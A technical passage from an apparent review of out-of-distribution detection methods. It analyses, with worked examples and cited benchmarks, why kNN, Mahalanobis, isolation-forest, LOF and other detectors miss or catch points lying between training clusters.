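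The number of neighbours also affects which points are flagged. If the score is the average distance to the four closest training points, the point at 2.0 scores 1.05, just above the threshold of 1.0. The detector then flags points between 1.85 and 2.15, which is 15% of the gap, and everything above 4.85 on the outside. Lazebnik's "inside OOD" points therefore come from the middles of wide gaps and are not a random sample of the points in gaps. His measurements of model error on inside OOD describe the error in those middles.

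### What changes with more neighbours

For $k > 1$, the detector accepts a point if at least $k$ of the balls cover it. Near an outer edge, these balls all belong to one cluster, but in a gap they can come from the clusters on both sides.

With $k = 4$, the closest training points to 2.0 are 1.0 and 3.0, both at distance 1.0, and then 0.9 and 3.1, both at 1.1, so its score is the fourth distance, 1.1. The closest to 5.0 are 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.7, so its score is 1.3. The two points were tied at $k = 1$, but the test now rates the gap point as more familiar. It gets the same score as 4.8, which is only 0.8 from the nearest training point. The highest score in the gap is 1.15, so a threshold of 1.2 would accept the entire gap and still flag 5.0.

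A sensible threshold for $k = 4$ would be much lower than 1.2. The table compares the two points with the training points, with each training point scored against the other 21.

| $k$ | Highest score of a training point | Score of 2.0 (gap) | Score of 5.0 (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

If the threshold is the highest training score, the detector flags both points up to $k = 10$, but the margin shrinks as $k$ grows. The gap point scores ten times the threshold at $k = 1$ and only 1.4 times at $k = 10$.

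At $k = 12$ the detector misses the gap point. Each cluster has only 11 points, so the twelfth neighbour of a training point is always in the other cluster, at least 2.1 away. The gap point, midway between the clusters, has six neighbours within 1.5 on each side, so it scores lower than every training point. The outside point still scores higher than all the training points. To detect gap points, $k$ should be well below the size of the smallest cluster.

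A very small $k$ has a drawback too, because a single stray training point can make the detector accept the inputs around it. If one lay at 2.0, a detector with $k = 1$ and $t = 0.1$ would accept everything from 1.9 to 2.1. With $k = 4$ and $t = 0.4$, it would still flag 2.0, because the stray point is only one of the four neighbours required within 0.4.

Sun and colleagues chose $k$ by validation, from values between 1 and 5,000. They used 50 for CIFAR-10, which is 1% of the images in a class, and 200 for CIFAR-100, which is 40%. For ImageNet they used 1,000, which by their count is the size of a whole class. A score that depends on that many neighbours can't show much detail between individual classes. This doesn't prove that their ImageNet detector misses gap points, since similar classes may form larger clusters.

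The ratio of $k$ to the number of stored images matters most. When Sun and colleagues kept only 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced $k$ to 10, average FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. In both cases, the ball around a test image had to contain about the same share of the data, so its radius was about the same.

Averaging the $k$ distances instead of using only the $k$-th made little difference in their tests. In the example, averaging at $k = 4$ halves the difference between the two scores, giving 1.05 for the gap point at 2.0 and 1.15 for the outside point at 5.0.

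The detector could also use the neighbours to test whether a point is in a gap or outside the clusters, with almost no extra computation. The four neighbours of 2.0 have an average position of 2.0, so they surround the point evenly. The four neighbours of 5.0 are all to one side of it, with an average of 3.85. The test only recognises gap points near the middle of a gap. The four neighbours of 1.5 are all in the first cluster, so the test would classify 1.5 as outside.

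### Deep nearest-neighbour detection

Sun and colleagues described their 2022 paper as the first to show that nearest-neighbour distance works for OOD detection with deep networks. It worked poorly when applied directly to a standard classifier's embeddings, but scaling each embedding to length one reduced FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Embeddings of ID images tend to be longer than those of OOD images, so without scaling, two ID images can be far apart just because their embeddings are long.

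Scaling puts all embeddings on a sphere of radius 1, where no two points are more than 2 apart, so outside points can no longer be arbitrarily far from the training data. Scaling can also remove a gap. If one cluster were near (1, 0) and another near (5, 0), the point (3, 0) would be between them, but after scaling all three would be at or near (1, 0). This can happen only when the clusters lie in nearly the same direction from the origin.

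The detector did well on the benchmarks of its time. With a network trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together, its FPR95 on ImageNet averaged 38.47% over four OOD sets. A Mahalanobis detector on the same network averaged 63.24%. The nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 varied widely between sets, from 15.55% for textures to 59.15% for photographs of places.

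Sun and colleagues also proved a theorem about when a distance threshold is the right decision rule. They assume that OOD points are equally likely anywhere outside the dense ID regions:

$$p_{\text{out}}(z) = \begin{cases} c_0 & \text{if } p_{\text{in}}(z) < c_1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the densities of ID and OOD embeddings, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The kNN distance estimates the ID density, because neighbours are close where the data are dense. On a sphere in $m$-dimensional space, the estimate is proportional to $k/(n\, r_k^{\,m-1})$. Under the assumption, accepting points with a small kNN distance is the same as accepting points with a high estimated probability of being ID. The assumption was chosen because nobody knows in advance where OOD inputs will appear.

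Assuming that OOD points are spread evenly gives each gap a weight equal to its share of the available space, which can be tiny. In the example, suppose OOD points are equally likely anywhere from −10 to 14, except in the two clusters. The gap takes up 2 of the 22 available units. A detector with $k = 1$ and $t = 1.0$ misses every gap point but still catches 82% of OOD points. If the range extends from −100 to 104, it catches 98% of OOD points but still misses every gap point. But if half of all OOD points fell in the gap and the other half were spread evenly over the outside regions of the original range, it would catch only 45%.

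An older theorem shows how the rule should change in that case. Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, compare a test point's kNN distance with the training points' kNN distances. They flag the test point if no more than 5% of the training points have a distance at least as large, which is essentially the usual 95% threshold. They prove that, with enough data, no other test catches more anomalies at the same false-alarm rate, provided the anomalies are spread evenly. For anomalies with some other known density, the score has to take that density into account.

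The best test compares how likely a point is under the ID and OOD densities. On a line, the ID density near a point is roughly $k/(2nr)$, so the ratio of OOD to ID density is proportional to $p_{\text{out}} \cdot r$. When half of the OOD points are in the gap, their density there is ten times the density outside. The best threshold for a gap point is then a tenth of the threshold for an outside point, for example 0.1 instead of 1.0. In $d$ dimensions the ratio is proportional to $p_{\text{out}} \cdot r^d$, so the two thresholds differ less. In ten dimensions, the same tenfold difference in density lowers the threshold for gap points by only 21%.

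Using two thresholds would require running the position test on every point, including those the distance test now accepts. Most ID points also have training data on both sides, so the lower threshold would apply to them and cause more false alarms. The user would also have to estimate how often OOD inputs fall in gaps, which is knowledge that Sun and colleagues wanted to do without.

Nearest-neighbour distance is now one standard method among many, and it came second to Mahalanobis distance in the *Mahalanobis++* tests. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* found that no method was best across all networks and OOD sets. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the classifier's outputs were best for near OOD sets. Scores that use the geometry of the embeddings, such as NNGuide, which combines similarity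 to the nearest neighbours with the classifier's confidence, became more competitive on more distant sets. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were mainly those that measure how much of an embedding is lost when a simpler model reconstructs it. The paper also cites a comparison of 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks, in which no detector was best for every way of training the network.

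The benchmark's near, mid and far groups don't separate gap points from outside points either.

### What theory guarantees when ID and OOD don't overlap

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that a detector cannot, in general, learn to separate ID from OOD inputs, even with plenty of training data and when the two distributions have disjoint supports, meaning that they have no point in common. In their setting, the detector learns from ID samples alone and is then tested on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs.

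Detection is difficult because many different pairs of distributions fit any finite training set. The 22 points in the example could come from a distribution that covers both ranges, in which case 0.55 is ID, or from one that produces only multiples of 0.1, in which case 0.55 could be OOD. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs are OOD, Garov and Chaudhuri show that no method can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every such pair. When half the inputs are OOD, this bound is 25%, while a detector that accepts everything has an expected error of 50%.

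Learning becomes possible if the ID and OOD supports are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart. The method accepts any point in the union of balls of radius $\tau$ around the training points. It never accepts an OOD point, even with very little training data, because by assumption no OOD point lies within $\tau$ of an ID point. Its only errors are false alarms in parts of the ID region that the training data don't yet cover, and these become rarer as the data grow. If the user also knows an upper limit on the diameter of the ID support, they can work out in advance how many training points are enough for a given error. Without such a limit the method still works, but the number needed depends on the unknown distribution.

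This guarantee is consistent with the $w/2$ rule. The method accepts every gap of width $2\tau$ or less, but the assumption rules out OOD points there. In the example, OOD inputs can occur at 2.0 only if $\tau$ is less than 1.0. A user who wrongly believed that $\tau$ was 1.5 would accept the whole gap and could not detect the mistake from the ID training data. A smaller $\tau$ is safer but needs more data to cover the clusters.

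Garov and Chaudhuri also replace the minimum distance with a limit on how fast a density can change. A density $f$ is Hölder continuous if

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le C\,\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$$

for some constants $C$ and $\gamma$. With disjoint supports and known constants, OOD detection is learnable if either the ID or the OOD density meets this condition. If the OOD density does, it must be zero at the edge of a cluster and can rise only gradually from there, so small balls around the training points contain few OOD points. If the ID density does, it must fall to zero before it reaches an OOD region, so a detector can accept only the denser ID regions and lose little.

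The first version of the assumption limits how much OOD probability a narrow gap can hold. On a line with $\gamma = 1$ and $C = 1$, the OOD density at a distance $u$ into a gap is at most $u$, so a gap of width $w$ can hold at most $w^2/4$ of the OOD probability. The gap of width 2 in the example could hold all of it, but a gap of width 0.2 could hold only 1%. A detector that misses such a narrow gap does little harm, because nearly all OOD inputs fall elsewhere.

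Another of their results assumes that the ID support is convex, so every point on a straight line between two ID points is also ID. The detector then accepts the convex hull of the training data. This works if the supports are disjoint and the ID distribution has a density, although nobody can say in advance how much data it will need. But a convex support has no gaps, so with the two clusters in the example, the detector would accept everything from 0 to 4, including 2.0.

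## Detectors with one centre or one threshold for all clusters

A nearest-neighbour test misses points in narrow gaps, because every point in a gap is within half the gap's width of the data. Some other detectors miss the middle of a gap however wide it is, because they treat several clusters as one population. They either measure every distance from a single centre or apply one threshold to clusters of very different density.

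### One centre

Suppose the training data form two equally large Gaussian clusters on a line, centred at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all the data has its mean at 0, where there are no data. Its variance is the variance within each cluster plus the variance between the two centres, 1 + 25 = 26, so its standard deviation is about 5.1.

The Mahalanobis distance of a point $x$ is then $|x|/5.1$. The midpoint of the gap scores 0, the centre of either cluster scores 0.98, and an outside point at 8 scores 1.57. The midpoint therefore gets the most in-distribution score on the line, although it is five within-cluster standard deviations from both centres. A threshold of about 1.30 accepts 95% of ID points, but it also accepts every point from −6.6 to 6.6, including the entire gap.

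For OOD points near the midpoint, AUROC is close to 0, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because almost every ID point scores higher than they do. Moving the clusters farther apart doesn't help. If they were at −50 and +50, the midpoint would still score 0 and the cluster centres would score almost exactly 1.

With two features, a single Gaussian misses points on the line between the clusters but detects points well to the side of it. For the two discs from earlier, with centres at (0, 0) and (10, 10), the pooled data have a standard deviation of 7.1 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it. The midpoint (5, 5) scores 0, the cluster centres score 1.0 and the outside point (12, 12) scores 1.4. But (0, 10), well to the side of the line, scores 14.1.

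### One Gaussian per class

Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector avoids this problem when each cluster is a separate class, because it measures the distance to the nearest class mean. If the clusters at −5 and +5 are two classes, the midpoint scores 5 and the outside point at 8 scores 3. With the usual 95% threshold of 1.96, the detector would flag everything between about −3 and 3.

The failure returns if one class contains both clusters, as a dog class might if it contained chihuahuas and great danes. Suppose class A consists of the clusters at −5 and +5, and class B is equally large, with its centre at 20 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean of A is 0, so the midpoint between its clusters again scores 0.

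Detection around B gets worse too, because all the classes share one covariance matrix. The variance is 26 within A and 1 within B, which averages to 13.5, a standard deviation of 3.7. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID points then accepts anything within 6.3 of either class mean. That includes a point at 14, which is six of B's standard deviations from B's mean. Giving each class its own covariance would fix detection around B, but the detector would still miss OOD points in the gap inside A.

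Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tests a detector built on one Gaussian per class. It takes features from two layers of a CIFAR-10 network, scales them to length one, and passes the Mahalanobis distance to a small second network along with two other measures of confidence. Its average AUROC over three OOD sets was 0.948, compared with 0.897 for kNN distance. However, Ray trained the second network partly on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, and one of the three test sets consists of other photographs from the same collection. The kNN detector used no such photographs, so the comparison doesn't show that Gaussians describe the classes better than stored neighbours do.

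### One threshold

A detector with no centre can still treat clusters as one population if it applies the same threshold to all of them. Suppose a sparse cluster has a training point at every whole number from 0 to 10, and a dense cluster has one every 0.1 from 12 to 13, so the gap between them runs from 10 to 12.

Scoring each training point by its distance to the nearest other training point gives 1.0 in the sparse cluster and 0.1 in the dense one. A threshold of 1.0 accepts all the training points, but it also accepts 11.4, which is 0.6 from the dense cluster. That distance is six times the spacing within the dense cluster, so 11.4 is clearly unusual for that cluster. A threshold of 0.5 flags 11.4 and still covers the whole sparse cluster, but it accepts 11.6, which is four spacings from the dense cluster.

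Zhu, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *CDF Transform-Shift*, state the condition under which some single threshold on kNN distance finds every anomaly. If $A$ is the set of anomalies, $C$ the set of normal points and $r_k$ the kNN distance, the condition is

$$\min_{y \in A} r_k(y) > \max_{x \in C} r_k(x).$$

A single threshold on distance to neighbours works only if every anomaly is further from its neighbours than any normal point is from its own. The example fails this condition because the anomaly at 11.4 scores 0.6, while normal points score up to 1.0.

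The right-hand side is a maximum over the whole dataset, so a sparse cluster can make the detector miss a gap far from it. Suppose two dense clusters with a spacing of 0.1 have a gap of 1.5 between them. A detector trained on these two alone could use a threshold of 0.1 and flag most of the gap. If the training set also includes a distant cluster with a spacing of 1.0, any threshold that accepts all the training points also accepts the whole gap, because no point in the gap is more than 0.75 from the data.

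Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to transform the data before measuring distances. The method stretches dense regions and shrinks sparse ones until the density is roughly uniform, then applies an ordinary kNN detector. It is based on comparing the density close to a point with the density in a wider area around it. For example, with windows extending 0.5 and 2 on either side, the point 11.6 has two training points in the narrow window and twelve in the wide one. Dividing by the window widths gives densities of 2 and 3, a ratio of 0.67. A training point in the middle of the sparse cluster, such as 5, has densities of 1 and 1.25, a ratio of 0.8.

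The point at 11.6 looks twice as normal as the point at 5 by density alone, but less normal than every training point by the ratio. The ratio result depends on choosing suitable windows, since a narrow window that reaches well into the dense cluster would give 11.6 a high ratio.

### The Local Outlier Factor

The best-known detector of this local kind is older. Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander proposed the Local Outlier Factor (LOF) in 2000. It compares the density around a point with the density around that point's own neighbours, in four steps:

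1. For each training point $B$, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, $r_k(B)$.
2. Define the reachability distance of a point $A$ from $B$ as the larger of $r_k(B)$ and the actual distance between them. Taking the larger value stops small random differences in distance within a cluster from affecting the score.
3. Average the reachability distances of $A$ from its $k$ nearest neighbours and take the reciprocal. This is the local density of $A$.
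4. Divide the average local density of those neighbours by the local density of $A$. The result is the LOF.

A point with a LOF near 1 lies in an area about as dense as those around its neighbours, while a point with a LOF well above 1 lies in a much sparser area than its neighbours do.

With $k = 1$, the nearest neighbour of 11.4 is 12.0, whose own nearest neighbour is 0.1 away. The reachability distance of 11.4 is 0.6, so its local density is 1/0.6 = 1.67. The local density of 12.0 is 1/0.1 = 10. The LOF of 11.4 is therefore 10/1.67 = 6, which equals its distance from the dense cluster divided by that cluster's spacing of 0.1. A new point at 5.4 in the sparse cluster has a local density of 1, and so does its neighbour, so its LOF is 1. Every training point in either cluster also has a LOF of 1.

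A LOF threshold of 1.5 would flag the part of the gap from 11.0 to 11.85. The detector would accept a strip of only 0.15 next to the dense cluster, but the entire half of the gap next to the sparse one. This is reasonable because every point in that half is within one spacing of the sparse cluster.

LOF compares a point's density with that of its neighbours, so it can go wrong where a sparse cluster lies close to a dense one and some of the neighbours come from the wrong cluster. With $k = 3$, the last training point of the sparse cluster, 10, has neighbours at 9, 8 and 12. The point at 12 belongs to the dense cluster and raises the average density of the neighbours, so the LOF of 10 is 3.5. The LOF of 11.4 is now only 3.0. No threshold can flag 11.4 and accept 10, although the detector can still catch 11.4 if 10 is among its 5% of false alarms.

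*ADBench*, a large comparison of anomaly detectors by Han and colleagues (2022), tested them on artificial anomalies of known types. To create local anomalies, the team fitted a mixture of Gaussians to normal data, multiplied each covariance matrix by five, and sampled from the resulting mixture, which scatters points around the edges of every cluster. They drew global anomalies uniformly from a box slightly larger than the range of the data. Among unsupervised detectors, LOF performed best on local anomalies and kNN distance performed best on global ones.

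These results fit the example, but they are not specifically about gap points, because local anomalies scatter in every direction from a cluster, including away from the other clusters, and a box around the data contains both gaps and outside regions. "Local" and "global" describe how far an anomaly is from the data relative to the local spacing, so a gap point can be either.

Local scaling doesn't always help with images. Lyu, Mo and Wong (2023), in *REB*, looked for defects in photographs of industrial products by comparing the embeddings of small patches with those of stored patches from flawless products. LOF and similar variants improved little on plain kNN distance. Lyu and colleagues then designed their own version, which normalises the distance from a test patch using the average distance from each stored patch to its neighbours. Their full system reached an AUROC of 99.5% on MVTec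 AD, a standard set of product photographs, but it also used a network trained on artificial defects, so local scaling accounts for only part of that figure.

### Can other standard detectors find gap points?

Lazebnik claims that several common detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, isolation forests, one-class support vector machines and Gaussian mixture models, cannot capture inside OOD. He didn't test any of them, but argues that they fail because they take the entire training set into account and are symmetric around its centre of mass.

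The claim is right about Mahalanobis distance from a single mean, which is symmetric around that mean by definition. The first reason can't be what matters, because Lazebnik's nearest-neighbour rule also uses the entire training set. The second reason doesn't apply to a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves. With one component per cluster, the mixture has a separate peak at each cluster. For clusters at −5 and +5, its density at the midpoint is about 134,000 times lower than at the cluster centres and about 1,500 times lower than at the outside point 8, which is closer to a cluster.

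A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training data. Its score is a weighted sum of kernels, which are bumps centred on training points, and it flags an input when the sum is too low. With the usual Gaussian kernel, the score is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are weights found in training and $\sigma$ is the width of the kernel. Whether it detects gap points depends on $\sigma$. Suppose an SVM has just two training points, −5 and +5. By symmetry their weights are equal, and we can set both to 1 without changing the ranking. The table compares two widths with the two Gaussian models.

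| Point | Single Gaussian (distance) | Mixture (density) | SVM, $\sigma = 1$ (score) | SVM, $\sigma = 5$ (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 0 | 0.0000015 | 0.0000075 | 1.21 |
| 5 (cluster centre) | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 8 (outside) | 1.57 | 0.0022 | 0.011 | 0.87 |

A high value means unfamiliar in the first column of results and familiar in the other three. The mixture and the narrow SVM both rank the midpoint as the least familiar of the three points. The wide SVM, like the single Gaussian, ranks it as the most familiar. With two equal bumps, the midpoint becomes the most familiar point once $\sigma$ reaches half the distance between them, because the bumps then merge into a single peak there.

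Users can get a wide kernel without meaning to. By default, scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, derives the width from the variance of the whole training set. For these two points, it gives a $\sigma$ of about 3.5. The midpoint then scores 0.74 and the outside point at 8 scores 0.70, so any threshold that flags the midpoint also flags the outside point, while a threshold between the two scores misses the midpoint. The gap between the clusters inflates the pooled variance, which widens the kernel and makes points in the gap harder to detect. A mixture with too few components can fail in a similar way if one component has to cover two clusters.

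### Isolation forests

Isolation forests can detect points in the gaps between clusters, but less readily than nearest-neighbour distance does. They score each point by the average number of random splits it passes through, and treat points with a low average as anomalous.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the expected depth exactly for data with one feature and fully grown trees. The $n$ training points divide the range of the data into $n-1$ intervals. If $s_j$ is the width of interval $j$ and $D_j$ is the distance from a training point $x_i$ to the far end of that interval, the expected depth of $x_i$ is

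$$\bar h(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \frac{s_j}{D_j}.$$

Each term is the probability that the point passes through a split in that interval. The expected depth of a new point between two training points changes linearly from the depth of one to the depth of the other. A new point beyond the last training point has the same depth as that training point, however far away it is.

The result applies to the earlier example of 22 training points, which lie at intervals of 0.1 from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4.

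| Points | Expected depth |
|---|---|
| Everything outside, and the outer training points 0 and 4 | 3.88 |
| Everything in the gap, and the inner training points 1 and 3 | 4.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 5.70 |

The forest gives every point in this gap the same depth, so it flags either the whole gap or none of it. Flagging the gap requires a threshold above 4.33, which also flags four of the 22 training points. A threshold just above 3.88 is enough to flag everything outside, and it flags two training points. The forest detects outside points more easily than gap points but, unlike a single Gaussian, scores the gap as more anomalous than the middle of a cluster.

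Widening the gap has little effect on the depth inside it. The split that separates the two clusters can count only once towards that depth, so in this example the depth never falls below 3.93, even if the gap is a thousand units wide. Nearest-neighbour distance, by contrast, keeps increasing as the gap widens.

A gap point is much easier to find if it is already in the training set. If we add a point at 2.0 to the 22 points, its expected depth is 3.34, the lowest of all, compared with 4.05 for the outer points 0 and 4. Isolation forests were designed to find odd points within a dataset, but an OOD detector usually trains on clean data and receives the gap point only later.

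Zheng and colleagues found that isolation forests are less sensitive than nearest-neighbour distance to anomalies between clusters, even when those anomalies are in the training set. They considered a single anomaly between two equal clusters. The forest ranks it as the most anomalous point only if its distance from both clusters exceeds a margin that grows with $\sqrt{n_0 \kappa}$, where $n_0$ is the number of normal points and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest spacing within the clusters. For kNN, the margin grows with $k$ times the difference between those two spacings and doesn't depend on $n_0$. The forest's advantage is that its margin doesn't depend on a good choice of $k$.

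The formula doesn't hold for several features. Zheng and colleagues show that it fails even for four points in the plane, where the expected depth is not the average of the depths on each feature.

### False familiar regions

With more than one feature, isolation forests can also give low anomaly scores to areas with no data. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) shows this with maps of the anomaly score for a forest trained on two round clusters, centred at (0, 10) and (10, 0). The forest correctly gave both clusters low scores, but it also gave low scores to two empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), which Hariri and colleagues call "ghost" clusters.

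The ghost regions appear because each split uses only one feature, so every cut through the plane is horizontal or vertical. A vertical cut that divides the cluster at (0, 10) can continue down through (0, 0), and a horizontal cut that divides the cluster at (10, 0) can continue across through the same point. An input at (0, 0) therefore passes through many splits made for other points and ends up deep in the trees, so the detector scores it as normal. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) likewise attributes these regions to the algorithm itself.

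The ghosts lie off the line between the clusters, inside the box around the training data but outside its convex hull, like (0, 10) in the two-disc example. The forest therefore tends to miss the kind of point that the single Gaussian flagged most strongly, with a score of 14.1, while the single Gaussian misses the midpoint. The empty regions a detector misses depend on how it summarises the data, so detectors do not all have the same blind spot between the clusters.

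Hariri and colleagues' extended forest makes its cuts at random angles. This removes the ghosts, which are empty regions that the standard forest gives low anomaly scores. The extended forest also gives the area directly between the two clusters a higher anomaly score, a detail the standard forest didn't capture. They trained both versions on 2,000 points from each of three shapes and then added 200 anomalies.

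| Training data | AUROC, standard forest | AUROC, extended forest |
|---|---|---|
| One round cluster | 0.919 | 0.999 |
| Two round clusters | 0.869 | 0.999 |
| Points along a sine wave | 0.809 | 0.924 |

The sine wave is one connected cluster with empty space between its hills. The standard forest treated the whole wave as a solid rectangle, so an anomaly between two hills received a very low score. The extended forest followed the curve more closely, but still far from perfectly.

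### Angles

Angle-based detection can miss points between clusters for a different reason. Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek proposed it in 2008 for data with many features, where distances become less informative. For a given point, the method measures the angle between the lines to two training points, and repeats this for every pair. A point far outside the data has all the training points in roughly the same direction, so the angles vary little. A point inside a cluster has neighbours all around it, so they vary a lot. The method flags points whose angles have low variance.

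A point in a gap also has data on several sides. Take two small, round, equally large clusters in the plane. Seen from the midpoint between them, two training points are about 0° apart if they belong to the same cluster and about 180° apart if they belong to different ones. The cosine of the angle is therefore about 1 for half the pairs and about −1 for the other half, so its variance is about 1, the maximum. The variance is about 0.56 at a cluster centre and close to 0 far outside both clusters. If the detector used only angles, it would rate the midpoint as more normal than a cluster centre.

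The actual method divides the cosine by the distances to the two training points and gives nearby pairs more weight. ID points have close neighbours that dominate the calculation, so they now look more normal than gap points. But the method still favours gap points over outside points. If the clusters are 10 apart, the midpoint is 5 from both and has a weighted variance of about 0.0016. An outside point on the same line, also 5 from the nearest cluster, has a weighted variance of about 0.0002. The gap point's variance is about eight times as high, so it looks more normal even though it is no closer to the data.

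### Boxes around local clusters

Some recent image detectors avoid a single centre by summarising many small clusters separately. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) divides the training images of each class into clusters and gives each cluster a box, defined by the lowest and highest value of every feature in that cluster. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images in the class, so a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images gets about 70 boxes.

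One score counts how many features of an input fall outside a box, and the other adds up how far outside they fall. For each score, the detector takes the lowest value over the boxes of the class that the network predicts. The table shows both scores for the two discs, first with one box around all the data and then with one box per disc.

| Point | One box, distance | Two boxes, count | Two boxes, distance |
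|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| (12, 12) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A detector with one box accepts both empty positions, the midpoint and (0, 10), but a detector with two boxes can flag both, even if the two discs belong to the same class. One Gaussian per class fails in that case.

The method's results depend on how the images are grouped. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that adding more clusters made little difference with single linkage, which joins clusters through their closest members and so produces long chains. A box around a long chain still contains a lot of empty space. With complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their most distant members and keeps them compact, results on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of clusters grew. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, more clusters slightly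 reduced AUROC on near OOD sets. With only a few images in a cluster, the minimum and maximum values are unreliable, so the boxes can become too tight as well as too loose.

The score for an input between two classes also depends on which class the network predicts. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore tested an average over all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. Suppose an input scores 2 against the nearest box of class A and 10 against the nearest box of class B, and the network gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. The original score is 2, while the average is 5.2. Averaging thus makes an input easier to flag when the network can't place it in one class. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, averaging raised the counting score's AUROC from 75.5% to 78.6% on near sets and from 91.8% to 95.1% on far sets, but it made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

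### Combining a local score with a single centre

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a nearest-neighbour score, computed on ordinary embeddings, to a Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score uses a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, without separate class means. The midpoint scored 0 under this same model.

Adding such a score can partly cancel the nearest-neighbour part's ability to detect points between clusters. In the example of clusters at −5 and +5, the points 0 and 10 are both 5 from the nearest cluster centre, so their nearest-neighbour distances are about the same. The single Gaussian penalises 10 but not 0, so the combined score makes the gap point look more familiar than the outside point.

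COMBOOD reduces this risk by fitting its Gaussian to the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer, instead of to the embeddings. Rajasekaran and colleagues observed that the distribution of each of these features has a single peak on ID data. This makes one Gaussian a more reasonable model for them, although features that each have a single peak can still form separate clusters together.

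On its own, the single Gaussian did best on images very unlike the training data. It reached an AUROC of 99.7% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.7% for kNN distance. It was worse than kNN on near-OOD sets, by 6 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 9 for CIFAR-100 and 18 for ImageNet. This gap grows with the number of classes, which would be expected if a single centre describes many classes poorly. But the two scores used different features, which could also explain the gap.

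Both 2026 papers use the same CIFAR networks and groups of OOD sets, and they report identical averages for kNN distance. The table shows AUROC in percent. The results for the boxes use the averaged counting score, and those for one Gaussian per class come from Yahiaoui and colleagues.

| Training data and OOD sets | One Gaussian per class | kNN distance | Bounding boxes | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
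| CIFAR-10, near | 84.2 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 89.7 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 58.7 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 69.4 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 85.9 |

Both new detectors clearly beat kNN distance on far sets. On near sets, they are about level with it for CIFAR-10 and slightly behind it for CIFAR-100. The figures for one Gaussian per class are less certain, because Rajasekaran and colleagues report 58.6% on the CIFAR-10 near sets, while Yahiaoui and colleagues report 84.2%.

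These averages don't show whether either detector is better at finding gap points. There is a clear geometric reason to expect that of the box method, because its accepted region excludes the space between clusters. There is no such reason for COMBOOD, and its gains could come entirely from images that lie beyond the clusters rather than between them.

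## Why the midpoint can be close to every cluster in high dimensions

In one dimension, a nearest-neighbour test easily flags the midpoint between two small, well-separated clusters. With hundreds of features, the same test can score the midpoint as more normal than most in-distribution points, even when the clusters don't overlap. A detector that fits one Gaussian to each class can make the same mistake.

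### Two round clusters

The effect follows from a derivation for ideal data. Suppose two equally large Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions have means $m$ and $-m$ and a standard deviation (SD) of $s$ in every direction. If a point $q$ is at distance $D$ from a cluster's mean, its squared distance to a random sample $x$ from that cluster averages

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q-x\rVert^2 = D^2 + s^2 d.$$

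The second term arises because $x$ deviates from the mean by about $s$ in each of the $d$ directions. The cluster is round, so the distribution of distances from $q$ to the cluster's samples depends only on $D$.

An ordinary ID point is about $s\sqrt d$ from its own cluster's mean, which puts two members of a cluster about $s\sqrt{2d}$ apart. The midpoint is $|m|$ from both means. On average, it is closer to the samples than they are to each other if

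$$|m| < s\sqrt d.$$

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has embeddings of 768 numbers. In that many dimensions, a typical cluster member is about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ SD from its centre. The midpoint between two clusters can therefore be no farther from either centre than a typical member is, even when the centres are up to about 55 SD apart. Such a gap is practically empty along the line between the centres, but two members of the same cluster are typically about 39 SD apart, because small differences in 768 directions add up.

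A kNN score uses the distance to the closest samples instead of the average distance, but in high dimensions the two are similar, an effect called distance concentration. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates it with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. Most are around 25, and none is below 20.

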